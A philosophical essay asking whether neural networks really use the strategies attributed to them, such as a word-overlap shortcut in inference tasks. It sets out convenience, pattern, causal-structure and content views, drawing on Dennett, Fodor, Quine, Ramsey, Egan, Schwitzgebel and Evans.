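# Do neural networks really have the strategies we attribute to them?

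## What it means to say that a neural network uses a strategy

Researchers often explain what a trained neural network does by attributing a strategy to it, meaning a rule, procedure or assumption that accounts for how the network gets from many different inputs to its outputs. The habit is older than present-day networks. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) reported that the designer of a chess-playing program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained nothing equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early", although it represented many other things explicitly.

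Dennett does not record what made the program play that way, but the cause may have been how it scored moves. Suppose the score included a point for every square its pieces attacked. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so early queen moves would tend to score well, and the program would keep bringing its queen out early without any instruction about queens. The designer's remark would then describe a by-product of the scoring. Dennett calls such features "emergent properties" of the program's computations, and he means nothing mysterious by the term.

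Dennett told the story to argue against Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) claimed that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner sentence with that content. As Dennett read this view, a program that thinks it should get its queen out early ought to contain an item with that meaning. Dennett generalised his objection with an imaginary case in which hamsters' decisions fit Bayesian probability theory. He saw no argument that the hamsters' brains must then contain formulas of the probability calculus, and he did not believe it.

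The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Fodor's 1987 reply to this problem. He granted that the program has more than a potential belief about its queen, since it actually operates on the belief. But he distinguished the rules by which a computer manipulates its data from the data themselves. Some rules have to be built into the machine without being written down, because something must carry out any written rules. The data have to be explicit, and in a chess program they are, because the board and pieces have their own symbols. The chess case is therefore compatible with the language of thought as long as the queen habit is one of the rules.

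This reply seems right as a defence of Fodor's hypothesis, but Fodor had earlier made a stronger claim. Dennett quotes a footnote from Fodor's 1975 book saying that a representation of the rules organisms follow is among the causes of their behaviour. The reply also does not fully explain the designer's remark. If the queen habit is an unwritten rule of operation, something must still make it the program's rule rather than just the designer's way of talking.

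### Inputs, weights, activations and training

People wrote the chess program, and they could at least read what they had written. A neural network offers much less to read.

It consists of many simple units joined by connections. An input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers on the first layer of units. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. A unit further along multiplies each number that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total (one common function turns negative totals into zero). The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In symbols, the activation of unit $j$ is

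$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a sending unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from it, and $f$ is the simple function. The activations of the last layer are the network's output. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay put once training is over.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the most widely used way of finding them from labelled examples, which goes by the name of backpropagation. Training starts from random weights and a large set of inputs with their desired outputs. The algorithm runs an example through the network, compares the actual output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. If $L$ (the "loss") measures the error and $\eta$ is a small step size, the simplest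 version of the change is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and the algorithm repeats it a great many times. Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, also learn in this way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that the main task there is to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, with the text itself supplying the right answer.

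The update formula has no term for rules. If fitting a pattern in the examples helps to reduce the error, training may adjust the weights to fit it, and the pattern is then a learned regularity. In an early case from 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs, mostly regular, in about 200 rounds, and during training it produced forms like "broked" for "break", much as children do. It is natural to say that the network had learned the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network did badly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on, and they took this as a sign that networks are poor at general rules.

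Inspecting the weights would not have ended that argument, because a trained network is a set of very long tables of numbers. The software that runs it does have lines of code, but these instruct the computer to multiply, add and move on to the next layer, and the same lines could run a network trained on quite different examples. We also can't normally match individual weights to rules. As Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, networks distribute what they learn, so each weight helps process many different inputs and no single number encodes a rule.

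Treating a network's weights as the rules and its activations as the data would extend Fodor's reply to networks only if activations count as explicit data, which is disputed. Some connectionists (researchers who model the mind with such networks) hold that a network processes symbols at a more abstract level of description, while others want to drop symbols from the account altogether.

### The word-overlap rule

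Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a shortcut that a network might learn from training on this task, which is to answer that the hypothesis follows whenever all of its words occur in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer in one of the paper's examples and the wrong answer in another.

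| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer by the overlap rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | follows | follows |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | follows | does not follow |

Both premises contain the same words, including every word of the hypothesis. Their word order differs, which changes who paid whom but doesn't affect the rule's result. A system that relies on overlap therefore gets the top row right without working out who paid. The rule also doesn't cover cases where the hypothesis contains a word that the premise lacks.

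A very simple network can behave this way, and a person could build one by hand, with the gap in the rule filled in. It has one input unit for each word of the hypothesis, with the value 1 if the word is missing from the premise and 0 if it is there. Every input unit connects to a single output unit with a weight of −1, and the output unit adds a constant of 0.5 to its total. A positive total means "follows", and a negative total means "does not follow". For both rows of the table no word is missing, so the total is 0.5 and the output is "follows". If the hypothesis is changed to "The actor paid the banker", one word is missing, so the total falls to −0.5 and the output is "does not follow". The network's only parameters are the −1 weights and the 0.5, and a reader who saw them without an explanation of the input units could not tell that they had anything to do with sentences.

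Trained networks are far messier than this, and their inputs do not come with the missing words already marked. McCoy and colleagues tested several of them on sentence pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. They write of models "adopting" heuristics and "assuming" that a premise entails certain hypotheses. But their reported result is that the models' behaviour was consistent with having adopted the heuristics, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the models made those assumptions.

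### Conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit representation

The question is hard partly because a system can be related to a rule in more than one way. Budding, building on work by the philosopher Martin Davies, distinguishes three ways.

The weakest sense is conformity. A system conforms to a rule when its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. A machine that looks up sentence pairs in a huge table of the overlap rule's answers conforms to that rule perfectly, although it never compares any words. One system can also conform to several rules at once. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog". A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could distinguish between the two rules. Even then, Budding notes,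 the rule that fit would only describe the network's behaviour, without identifying anything inside the network that causes it.

At the other end, the system represents the rule explicitly, as an item that it stores, retrieves and applies. This is how expert systems work, such as Cyc, a long-running project to build a large base of hand-written facts and rules. An overlap program of this kind would store the rule as a statement in its database and consult it for each sentence pair. Budding denies that neural networks have explicit knowledge of rules in this sense, because they do not consult a store of rules.

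Tacit knowledge lies in between. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when its causal structure matches the structure of the rule, even though the rule isn't written down anywhere in the system. The hand-built network seems to be a simple case, if the term can apply to anything so small. All its answers go through one unit that totals the missing words, so raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the network accept one missing word in every sentence pair, including untried pairs. To get the same change from the look-up machine, the clerk would have to correct the table's entries one at a time. The two systems gave identical answers before these changes, but they respond differently to an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to their insides. Davies set more exact conditions for tacit knowledge and doubted that neural networks could meet them, but Budding thinks that language models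 can.

Budding acknowledges that many philosophers would not call such states "knowledge", since knowing something usually involves a justified true belief and a grasp of the concepts in it. The overlap rule is also false as a general claim about sentences, and nobody can know what is false. "Tacit knowledge" is best read as a technical term for the match between causes and rule. Budding also mentions another way to distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge, which depends on whether anyone could, even in principle, describe the relevant structure in meaningful terms. By that definition, a rule that researchers had located and described inside a network would be explicit. "Explicit" more usually means that the system has the rule as an item to consult, and this sense fits the chess example.

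### The question, and four answers to it

When a researcher says that a trained network uses the overlap rule, the claim could be a fact about the network's cognition or a summary that is useful to us. If it is a fact about cognition, the network assumes the rule, relies on it, or relates to it in some similar way, and would do so even if nobody had ever described the network, whereas in a useful summary the rule is part of the researcher's description. People who disagree about which it is can still agree on every prediction the claim yields.

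An example from Dennett shows that there can be a fact about how a system reaches its answers, beyond the answers themselves. A person can divide 67 by 12 by repeatedly subtracting 12 and counting the subtractions, or by long division. Both methods give 5 with 7 left over, but which one a particular person uses is an empirical matter, and Dennett adds that asking the person is not always the best way to settle it. Psychologists can look at reaction times and patterns of error instead. But a fact about a process need not be a fact about cognition. Dennett also mentions a diving bell, which reaches its resting depth through smaller and smaller corrections. A calculation could describe those corrections exactly, but presumably the bell does not compute its depth. Similarly, something inside a network could match the overlap rule very well, and "assumes" could still be the wrong word for it.

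Whether a network uses a strategy is a separate question from whether it is conscious or understands the sentences it processes. A network that relied on the overlap rule, for example, would get answers without working out who paid whom, so showing that it has this strategy would, if anything, count against its understanding. Millière and Buckner likewise discuss representation, belief-like attitudes, reasoning and consciousness separately, since evidence on one may leave the others open. They also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a language model can do nothing except predict words because its early training optimised prediction. A network may have a strategy even if its training never specified one.

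Philosophers have long disagreed in a similar way about human belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), representationalists think that a believer must have an inner representation with the right content and role, while dispositionalists look to the pattern of what the believer does and would do. The entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and fits in perfectly. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head, but the two camps disagree about whether a strange enough discovery there could show that he lacks them.

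Applied to the network and the overlap rule, the main positions are these:

- The convenience view is that attributing the rule helps the theorist but reports no cognitive state of the network.
- On the pattern view, to have the strategy just is to behave in a way that the attribution predicts well and compactly.
- The causal-structure view requires that the causes inside the network be organised as the rule says.
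- According to the content view, the network has the strategy when some state of it carries a content, such as that sentences with the same words agree in meaning, which can be true or false, or reliable or unreliable.

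## The case that strategies belong to the description, not the network

Holders of the convenience view can accept that a network's answers match the overlap rule, and that anyone who knows the rule can predict most of the network's future answers. They deny that the network therefore assumes or relies on the rule. A falling stone matches the law of falling bodies much more closely than any trained network is likely to match the overlap rule, and nobody thinks the stone relies on the law. Good prediction is therefore not enough to show that a network has a strategy, and anyone who thinks networks have strategies needs to explain what else is required.

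### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, used the example of falling bodies in an argument about grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers of a language implicitly have one particular system of rules in mind, and that linguists should try to find it. Quine imagined two grammars of English that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

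Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only half of them. For Quine, a rule guides someone's behavior only if it helps cause that behavior and the person knows the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

It is easy to build the same situation for the overlap rule. Let $P$ be the set of words in the premise and $H$ the set of words in the hypothesis. One procedure takes the words of the hypothesis in turn, looks for each in the premise, and answers "follows" if it finds them all. Another procedure counts the different words in the premise, counts the different words in both sentences taken together, and answers "follows" if the two counts are equal. Since

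$$H \subseteq P \iff |P \cup H| = |P|$$

the procedures agree on every pair of sentences that anyone could write. A network that fits one of them fits the other. If its only outputs are "follows" and "does not follow", it can't state either, so by Quine's standard neither procedure guides it.

Asking a network that can talk which strategy it uses may not help much. Quine raised a similar doubt about asking native speakers which of two grammars is right. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which parts are real wouldn't help, he thought, because the linguist hasn't yet said what would make a part real, and so doesn't understand the question either. We do at least understand the question when we ask about the two overlap procedures. But if a chatbot replies that it counts words, we still need separate evidence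 that this reply has anything to do with how it reached its earlier answers.

Assuming that the simplest rule is the one in use doesn't help either. Quine pointed out that if only one manageable system of rules fits the sentences, the linguist can choose it for its simplicity and never mention what speakers have in mind. The claim about speakers' minds adds something only when several manageable systems fit, and then simplicity may not be enough to decide between them.

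The best reply to Quine starts from his concession that evidence might favour one equivalent system over another. He asked for such evidence, suggested that a speaker's readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence and not others might count, and could imagine an inquiry that would convince him. The two overlap procedures also differ in the errors they produce. Sometimes counting a repeated word twice will cause errors in a system that compares counts, but looking up the same word twice does no harm. The philosopher Gareth Evans later answered Quine by looking at what causes the answers, and in a network researchers can inspect those causes.

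Quine's requirement that the rule-follower be able to state the rule also looks too strong. Many people can do long division but would struggle to state the rule for it, and it would be odd to conclude that the rule has no part in what they do.

This argument doesn't depend on any facts about networks. If it showed that a network has no strategy of its own, it would also show that an English speaker has no grammar of her own beyond what she learned at school. Quine was willing to accept that conclusion until someone produced better criteria. Someone who finds it hard to believe about people can't use the argument against networks alone.

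### Sixteen propositions in one network

A different argument does depend on how networks work. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) claimed that if networks of a certain kind are the right model of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off) doesn't exist. They took no position on whether such networks are the right model.

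They started from a set of commonsense assumptions about beliefs, which they called propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are states with meanings that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They are also functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one without much change to the rest. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Discrete beliefs can also be active or idle on a given occasion. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief could expose the butler's alibi as a lie. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he drew on one belief, the other or both.

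Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network and argued that there is no such fact about it. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. It learned to judge 16 propositions, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Eight of the inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded what the sentence said about it, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which it had been trained on.

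If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, Network A contains 68 weights and five biases (constants added to a unit's total, like the 0.5 in the hand-built overlap network). Not all of these numbers affect each answer, because half of the input units are at zero when the network receives "Dogs have fur". But each number helps with many propositions, and information about each proposition is spread over many numbers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped cause a particular answer. They contrasted this with an older kind of memory model in which every proposition has its own labelled node, which a programmer can delete without changing the others.

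Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference could count as the added belief. Networks trained on slightly different lists would differ again. All of them store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers argue that they share no feature that a theory of networks could describe. If that is right, "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a natural kind of network.

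Someone who holds the convenience view can extend it to strategies. If we can't identify any state of a trained network as the belief that dogs have fur, perhaps we can't identify any state as the overlap rule either.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 with a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple network that can gain or lose a single representation even though that representation is spread over the network. If the example works, a belief can be both distributed and discrete. Defenders of the original argument answered that no feature of the network was truly both. Even if they were right, the failure of one counterexample is not enough to establish the original argument. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that networks like theirs might contain a hidden discrete code, and that its discovery would seriously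 undermine their case. They thought it was up to critics to show that such a code was likely. That was a fair demand in 1990, but it makes their conclusion depend on what later researchers would find inside these networks.

Ramsey and colleagues infer that, because a network has no discrete part for each proposition, the representation of a proposition plays no causal role. Egan's own reply is that this inference assumes only a discrete part can be a cause, and she finds no argument for that assumption. She compares beliefs with genes. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and the gene has a distinct role in the development of the organism. The gene's complicated chemical structure may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry, but this does not undermine the geneticists' claim. Likewise, a belief could be a cause even if a theory written in terms of weights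 and units never singled it out.

This seems right, but Egan's comparison shows only that a belief or strategy could exist in a network as a set of distributed causes. Geneticists had independent reasons, from patterns of inheritance, to think that there was a gene. To conclude that a network has a particular belief or strategy, we would similarly need something that singles out one set of distributed causes.

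The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports later work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that challenges the claim that networks with the same information have nothing in common. They compared networks of different structures trained on the same task and found strongly similar activation patterns, using a measure that works even when the networks have different numbers of units. So networks with very different weights can share features. But these are features of activations, and Ramsey and colleagues denied that an activation pattern could be a belief. An activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas a person can go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.

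I think another reply matters more for strategies than any of these. The 1990 argument is about beliefs that someone can have one at a time and use on one occasion but not another, whereas a strategy is supposed to cover many inputs. If the same weights take part in all of a network's answers, that is hard to reconcile with sixteen separate beliefs, but it's roughly what we would expect if a single rule produced all the answers.

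The published codes for Network A even allow such a rule. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs each contain at least four ones, and the codes for scales, fins and gills each contain two. A system could answer "true" whenever a dog or cat comes with four or more ones, or a fish with fewer than four. This rule gets all sixteen propositions right, as well as both untried ones and "Fish have eggs". That doesn't show that Network A had found the rule, because a rule can fit a system's answers without guiding them. But if it had, a search for sixteen stored beliefs would miss it. The 1990 argument keeps some force where a network might have two strategies, because we would then need to say which one produced a particular answer.

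Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a more cautious argument about modern networks, which are much larger than Network A. He finds no good general reason to think that their parts stand for individual aspects of what the network models, as each variable in a simple statistical equation might stand for height or weight. He thinks a deep network is more like a highly idealised physical model of a fluid, in which points on a grid reproduce the large-scale flow although no point corresponds to any particular bit of fluid.

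Duede's argument supports the convenience view less than it may seem to. He grants that networks obviously have representations in the sense common in neuroscience, which are internal mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour. He also distinguishes interpretations of how a model reaches its outputs from interpretations of the world it models, and the claim that a network uses word overlap is about how it reaches its outputs. His conclusion is about what the available evidence justified, so new evidence about the insides of networks could change it.

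### Weights as dispositions

Some critics of the 1990 argument suggested that a network's standing beliefs are its dispositions. Network A would believe that dogs have fur because it tends to enter a certain activation pattern when given that proposition, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions last long enough to be beliefs but are not separate enough from one another. The network's tendency to respond to the proposition about the hotel is functionally inseparable from its tendency to respond to the one about the train, so it could not be true that one tendency helped produce Clouseau's conclusion while the other played no part.

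In his later book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objects more broadly to the idea that a network's weights contain "tacit representations". He argues that these are only dispositions and do not function as representations. A sugar cube shows why one might think so. Its molecular structure explains why it dissolves in water, and we gain nothing by adding that the structure tacitly represents the rule "dissolve when wet". Similarly, a network's weights cause it to answer "follows" when the words overlap, and this causal explanation seems complete without saying that the weights represent a rule about words. To explain how a driver uses a road map, however, we have to mention which roads its lines stand for.

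The natural reply is that a strategy can be more than a disposition to give certain answers without being a representation. The look-up machine and the hand-built network are disposed to give the same answers, but they work differently inside. If the overlap strategy lies in how the network works, then the look-up machine lacks it, and describing both systems only by their dispositions omits this difference. Ramsey could accept this and still refuse to call the network's inner organisation a representation. His objection is therefore much stronger against the content view than against the causal-structure view, which does not require strategies to be representations.

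The case also depends partly on facts about networks. The general point about dispositions applies to sugar as much as to software. But a network might contain a state that tracks word overlap and that later layers use for several purposes. Such a state would more plausibly function as a representation than the weights as a whole.

### The rule as a gloss

Even a complete account of the causes inside a network might leave the content of its strategy up to us. In her 1995 paper, Egan supposed for the sake of argument that the meanings we assign to a network's states might be only a heuristic for keeping track of what the network is doing. A related idea is central to her later work. She holds that a computational theory of an ability specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes and how its physical states carry out the computation. What those states are about in everyday terms,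 which she calls their cognitive content, belongs to a gloss on the theory. The gloss serves the theorist's explanatory purposes by connecting the mathematics to the ability being explained.

The hand-built overlap network's arithmetic becomes a rule about sentences only when we read an input of 1 as a missing word and a positive total as "follows". A warehouse could use the same device to check parcels, with an input of 1 for a missing item and a positive total for "ready to send". The computation would be the same, but it would be absurd to say that the warehouse device assumes that sentences with the same words agree in meaning, so that assumption appears to come from how we interpret the numbers.

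One can answer that theorists aren't free to choose the gloss. Sentence pairs cause the inputs of a trained inference network, and errors on labelled sentence pairs shaped its weights. These facts don't depend on any theorist's interests. A researcher who said that the network assumes something about parcels would be wrong, not just unhelpful. A defender of Egan can reply that these causal links matter only because we want to explain how the network handles sentences. The disagreement is then about whether a system's links to its surroundings help determine what its states mean, or only make one interpretation more useful to us. Facts about networks won't settle this, and the same disagreement arises over theories of human vision.

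But even if the gloss argument succeeds, only part of a strategy belongs to the description. The device adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold in both the warehouse and the language laboratory, and that procedure belongs to the theory proper. So the network would still work by one procedure and not another, but whether it assumes something about sentences would depend on the interpreter.

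### Patterns that nobody has to notice

The arguments so far distinguish useful descriptions of a network from facts about it. Daniel Dennett came to reject that distinction, at least for belief. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds hints in Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" that crediting complex systems with beliefs is convenient but, strictly speaking, a mistake. By the end of that decade, Dennett held that if the most predictive interpretation of a system's behaviour includes a certain belief, then the system really has that belief, because there is nothing more to having a belief than that.

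Byrne develops the idea with an imaginary Ideal Interpreter, who knows every relevant fact about a subject except what the subject thinks. The subject believes something if and only if this interpreter would be disposed to say so. Actual interpreters can therefore be wrong, and a subject may have beliefs that nobody has noticed. Byrne distinguishes this from a view that likens having a belief to having style or talent, which might depend on who is judging.

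One can still ask why a predictive interpretation should count as true. Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes a test that doesn't refer to interpreters. Under this test, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every case. His example was a set of pictures made of black and white dots, all showing the same row of alternating black and white blocks with different amounts of random noise added.

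Some arithmetic shows how the test works. Suppose that a picture has 900 dots. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to describe the blocks, which takes very little, and then to record which dots are exceptions. If a share $p$ of the dots are exceptions at random, the shortest code for them takes on average about $900 \times H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

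| Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved, before the cost of describing the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 25% noise the picture looks messy, but the pattern is still there, because a record of the picture is shorter if it mentions the pattern. At 50% no trace of the original blocks remains. Both results hold whether or not anyone has looked at the picture.

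The same test applies to a network's own answers, including its mistakes, rather than to the correct answers. Suppose a network judges 10,000 sentence pairs and answers "follows" about half the time. A plain list of its answers takes about 10,000 bits. If the overlap rule predicts 95% of them, listing the exceptions takes only about 2,900 bits and stating the rule takes a sentence or two, so on the pattern view the network has the strategy to a high degree. If the network almost always answered "follows", the rule "always answer follows" would do nearly as well as the overlap rule, and only the additional bits the overlap rule saved would count in its favor.

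On the pattern view, what matters is whether a description shortens the record of a network's behaviour, which is separate from whether it is convenient. A label can help researchers remember the behaviour without shortening the record, and a rule too complicated for anyone to use can still shorten it a great deal. The length of a description does depend on its language, as a holder of the convenience view might object. The overlap rule takes one sentence in English, but might take pages in a notation that had no word for "word". But translating from one general-purpose notation to another adds a fixed length, however many answers the record contains. If the rule saves something on every thousand answers, the savings will exceed that added length once the record is long enough. For short records, the choice of language can still determine whether the rule shortens the record.

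The pattern view has more trouble with systems that produce the right pattern in the wrong way. The look-up machine passes the test as well as the hand-built network does. Byrne discusses a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer holds a huge but finite list of what a typical person would do after any given history and stimulation. Peacocke says this body has no beliefs or desires and is only a marionette. Byrne thinks this verdict is debatable, and adds that we could tell the Ideal Interpreter about any inner facts that would rule out belief. The pattern theorist could then agree with common sense about such cases, but whether a system has beliefs would no longer depend on its behaviour alone.

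The difficulty is sharper for strategies than for beliefs. In his division example, Dennett himself treats a person's method as an empirical question. A pattern theorist can often identify the method by including reaction times and typical errors in the data. But two methods that matched in those respects too would count as one strategy on the pattern view, which is hard to accept when they involve different steps.

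### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism about belief, which says that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on deep cognitive or neural structure. In his own version, the relevant facts are dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain conscious experiences, and to move into other mental states such as further beliefs. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to tend to say so, to refuse to wear them, to recoil at seeing them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, and so on. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains her sociable behaviour, but her extraversion consists in the overall pattern, not in whatever explains it.

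Schwitzgebel supports the view partly with imagined cases. If an alien whose insides were as unlike ours as possible recoiled from plaid dungarees in every way that we do, most of us would say that it finds them hideous. A creature built like us inside, but with none of these tendencies, would not find them hideous. He also argues from what we use the word "belief" for. If we reserved the word for beings with our own architecture, and used another word for beings that act, feel and infer in the same ways with a different one, we would soon want a third word for what the two groups have in common. We would use that third word in daily life, because we care what people do, feel and infer.

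This is a plausible account of belief, but the argument from our interests works less well for strategies. Someone choosing a birthday present needs to know what a friend would like, and the friend's architecture makes no difference. A researcher who says that a network relies on word overlap often wants to know what will happen if she retrains the network or changes something inside it. As we saw, the look-up machine and the hand-built network need different repairs, so she has a practical reason to describe them differently. Researchers also use the word "strategy" for different kinds of thing. An assumption, such as that sentences with the same words agree in meaning, is like a belief, and a superficial account of it is plausible. A procedure is a way of getting from input to output, and a system's outward behavior may not settle which procedure it follows.

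Superficialism also gives only limited support for attributing beliefs to networks. On Schwitzgebel's account, a being with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer. For robots and language models, he proposes the term "belief*", which drops the requirement of experience. A language model might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and often draws on the point when other questions make it relevant. A network that only sorts sentence pairs can do hardly any of this. It can't state that sentences with the same words agree in meaning, or apply the point in a conversation about newspaper headlines. It shows one narrow part of the pattern we would expect of someone who held the assumption. Even if the overlap rule predicted all its answers, a superficialist could reasonably say that the network doesn't hold the assumption, or that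 it is an in-between case.

Unlike the general claim that belief lies on the surface, this result depends on facts about particular networks, because some have a much wider range of behaviour than others.

### More than one good interpretation

A recent objection may reduce the pattern view to the convenience view. It concerns "propositional interpretability", the philosopher David Chalmers's 2025 proposal to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. One of his aims is thought logging, which would turn a system's internal processes into a running record of its attitudes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises an old problem from Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, several incompatible interpretations may be equally good. Thought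 logging would then have no unique record to recover, and the log would depend on the interpreter's choices.

The word-overlap case illustrates how this can happen. On one interpretation, a network aims to say whether the hypothesis follows, and falsely assumes that it does when the words are shared. On another, it aims to report whether the words are shared, and assumes nothing about whether the hypothesis follows. The two interpretations predict exactly the same answers because the difference in aim makes up for the difference in assumption, so testing more sentence pairs of the same kind will never distinguish between them.

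According to the abstract, the objection applies even when the interpreter considers a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour, and requires the attitudes to be rational. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to interpretation or find stricter constraints. But it argues only that interpretations may tie, without showing that they do for any actual system. Facts about a network's inputs, training and internal processing could favour one interpretation, and we have to check whether they do case by case.

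A pattern theorist can also accept that two interpretations are sometimes equally good. According to Byrne, both Dennett and Davidson held that it is sometimes indeterminate exactly what a subject believes. If the Ideal Interpreter finds two interpretations equally good, she can report that it is indeterminate which is right, and her report may be correct. Some facts can still be determinate. The two interpretations of the overlap network differ on what it assumes and what it is trying to do, but on both, its answer depends on whether the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

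## The case that a strategy is a causal structure inside the network

The look-up machine and the hand-built network give the same answers but respond differently to interventions, and the causal-structure view relies on this difference. On this view, a network uses the overlap rule if one part of it is causally responsible for its answers to all the sentence pairs the rule covers. Whether it has such a part doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. The philosopher Gareth Evans developed the idea in 1981 for speakers of a language, and it offers an answer to Quine's doubt that anything could decide between two equivalent grammars.

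### A language with 100 sentences

Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald". Every sentence pairs one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. A theory of meaning for this language has to give the conditions under which each sentence is true. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the debate that followed, compares three such theories.

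The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The word theory has 21, one for each of the 20 words and one for combining them. Under the combination axiom, a sentence is true if the thing named has the property that the predicate stands for. The predicate theory has 20 axioms because it builds the combination into the axioms for the predicates. For example, its axiom for "is bald" is that any name followed by "is bald" makes a true sentence if the thing named is bald.

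All three theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, so anyone who understands the language conforms to all of them. Evans proposed that someone who tacitly knows a theory of meaning has a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this approach, the axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the form of the theory has to fit the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. A speaker with the list theory has 100 separate states, while a speaker with the word theory has one state for "John" that helps her understand all ten sentences about John.

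The theories therefore make different predictions about what happens when a speaker's understanding changes.

| Event | List theory | Word theory | Predicate theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns an eleventh name | She has ten new sentences to learn one by one | She understands ten new sentences once she knows the name | Same as the word theory |
| The speaker loses the axiom for one sentence or word | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences that share a word | Same as the word theory |
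| The speaker changes how names and predicates combine | She makes 100 changes | She makes one change | She makes ten changes |

Ten well-chosen sentences contain all twenty words. A speaker who can work out what the words mean from those ten could then understand the other ninety, but under the list theory she would have no way to do this. The pattern of sentences a speaker loses can be just as informative. Suppose an injury leaves her unable to understand ten of the sentences, all containing the same word. If she had 100 independent states and lost ten at random, the chance that all ten sentences would share a word would be less than one in 800 billion.

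Evidence about learning and loss doesn't distinguish the word theory from the predicate theory, so Martin Davies, whose conditions for tacit knowledge Budding later took up, added evidence about revision. Suppose people start using their plain sentences to talk about yesterday, so that "John is bald" is true if John was bald yesterday. A speaker with a separate rule of combination can make this change once for the whole language, while a speaker with the predicate theory has to make it for each predicate. In the title of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether a five per cent difference can matter, presumably referring to the difference between 20 and 21 axioms.

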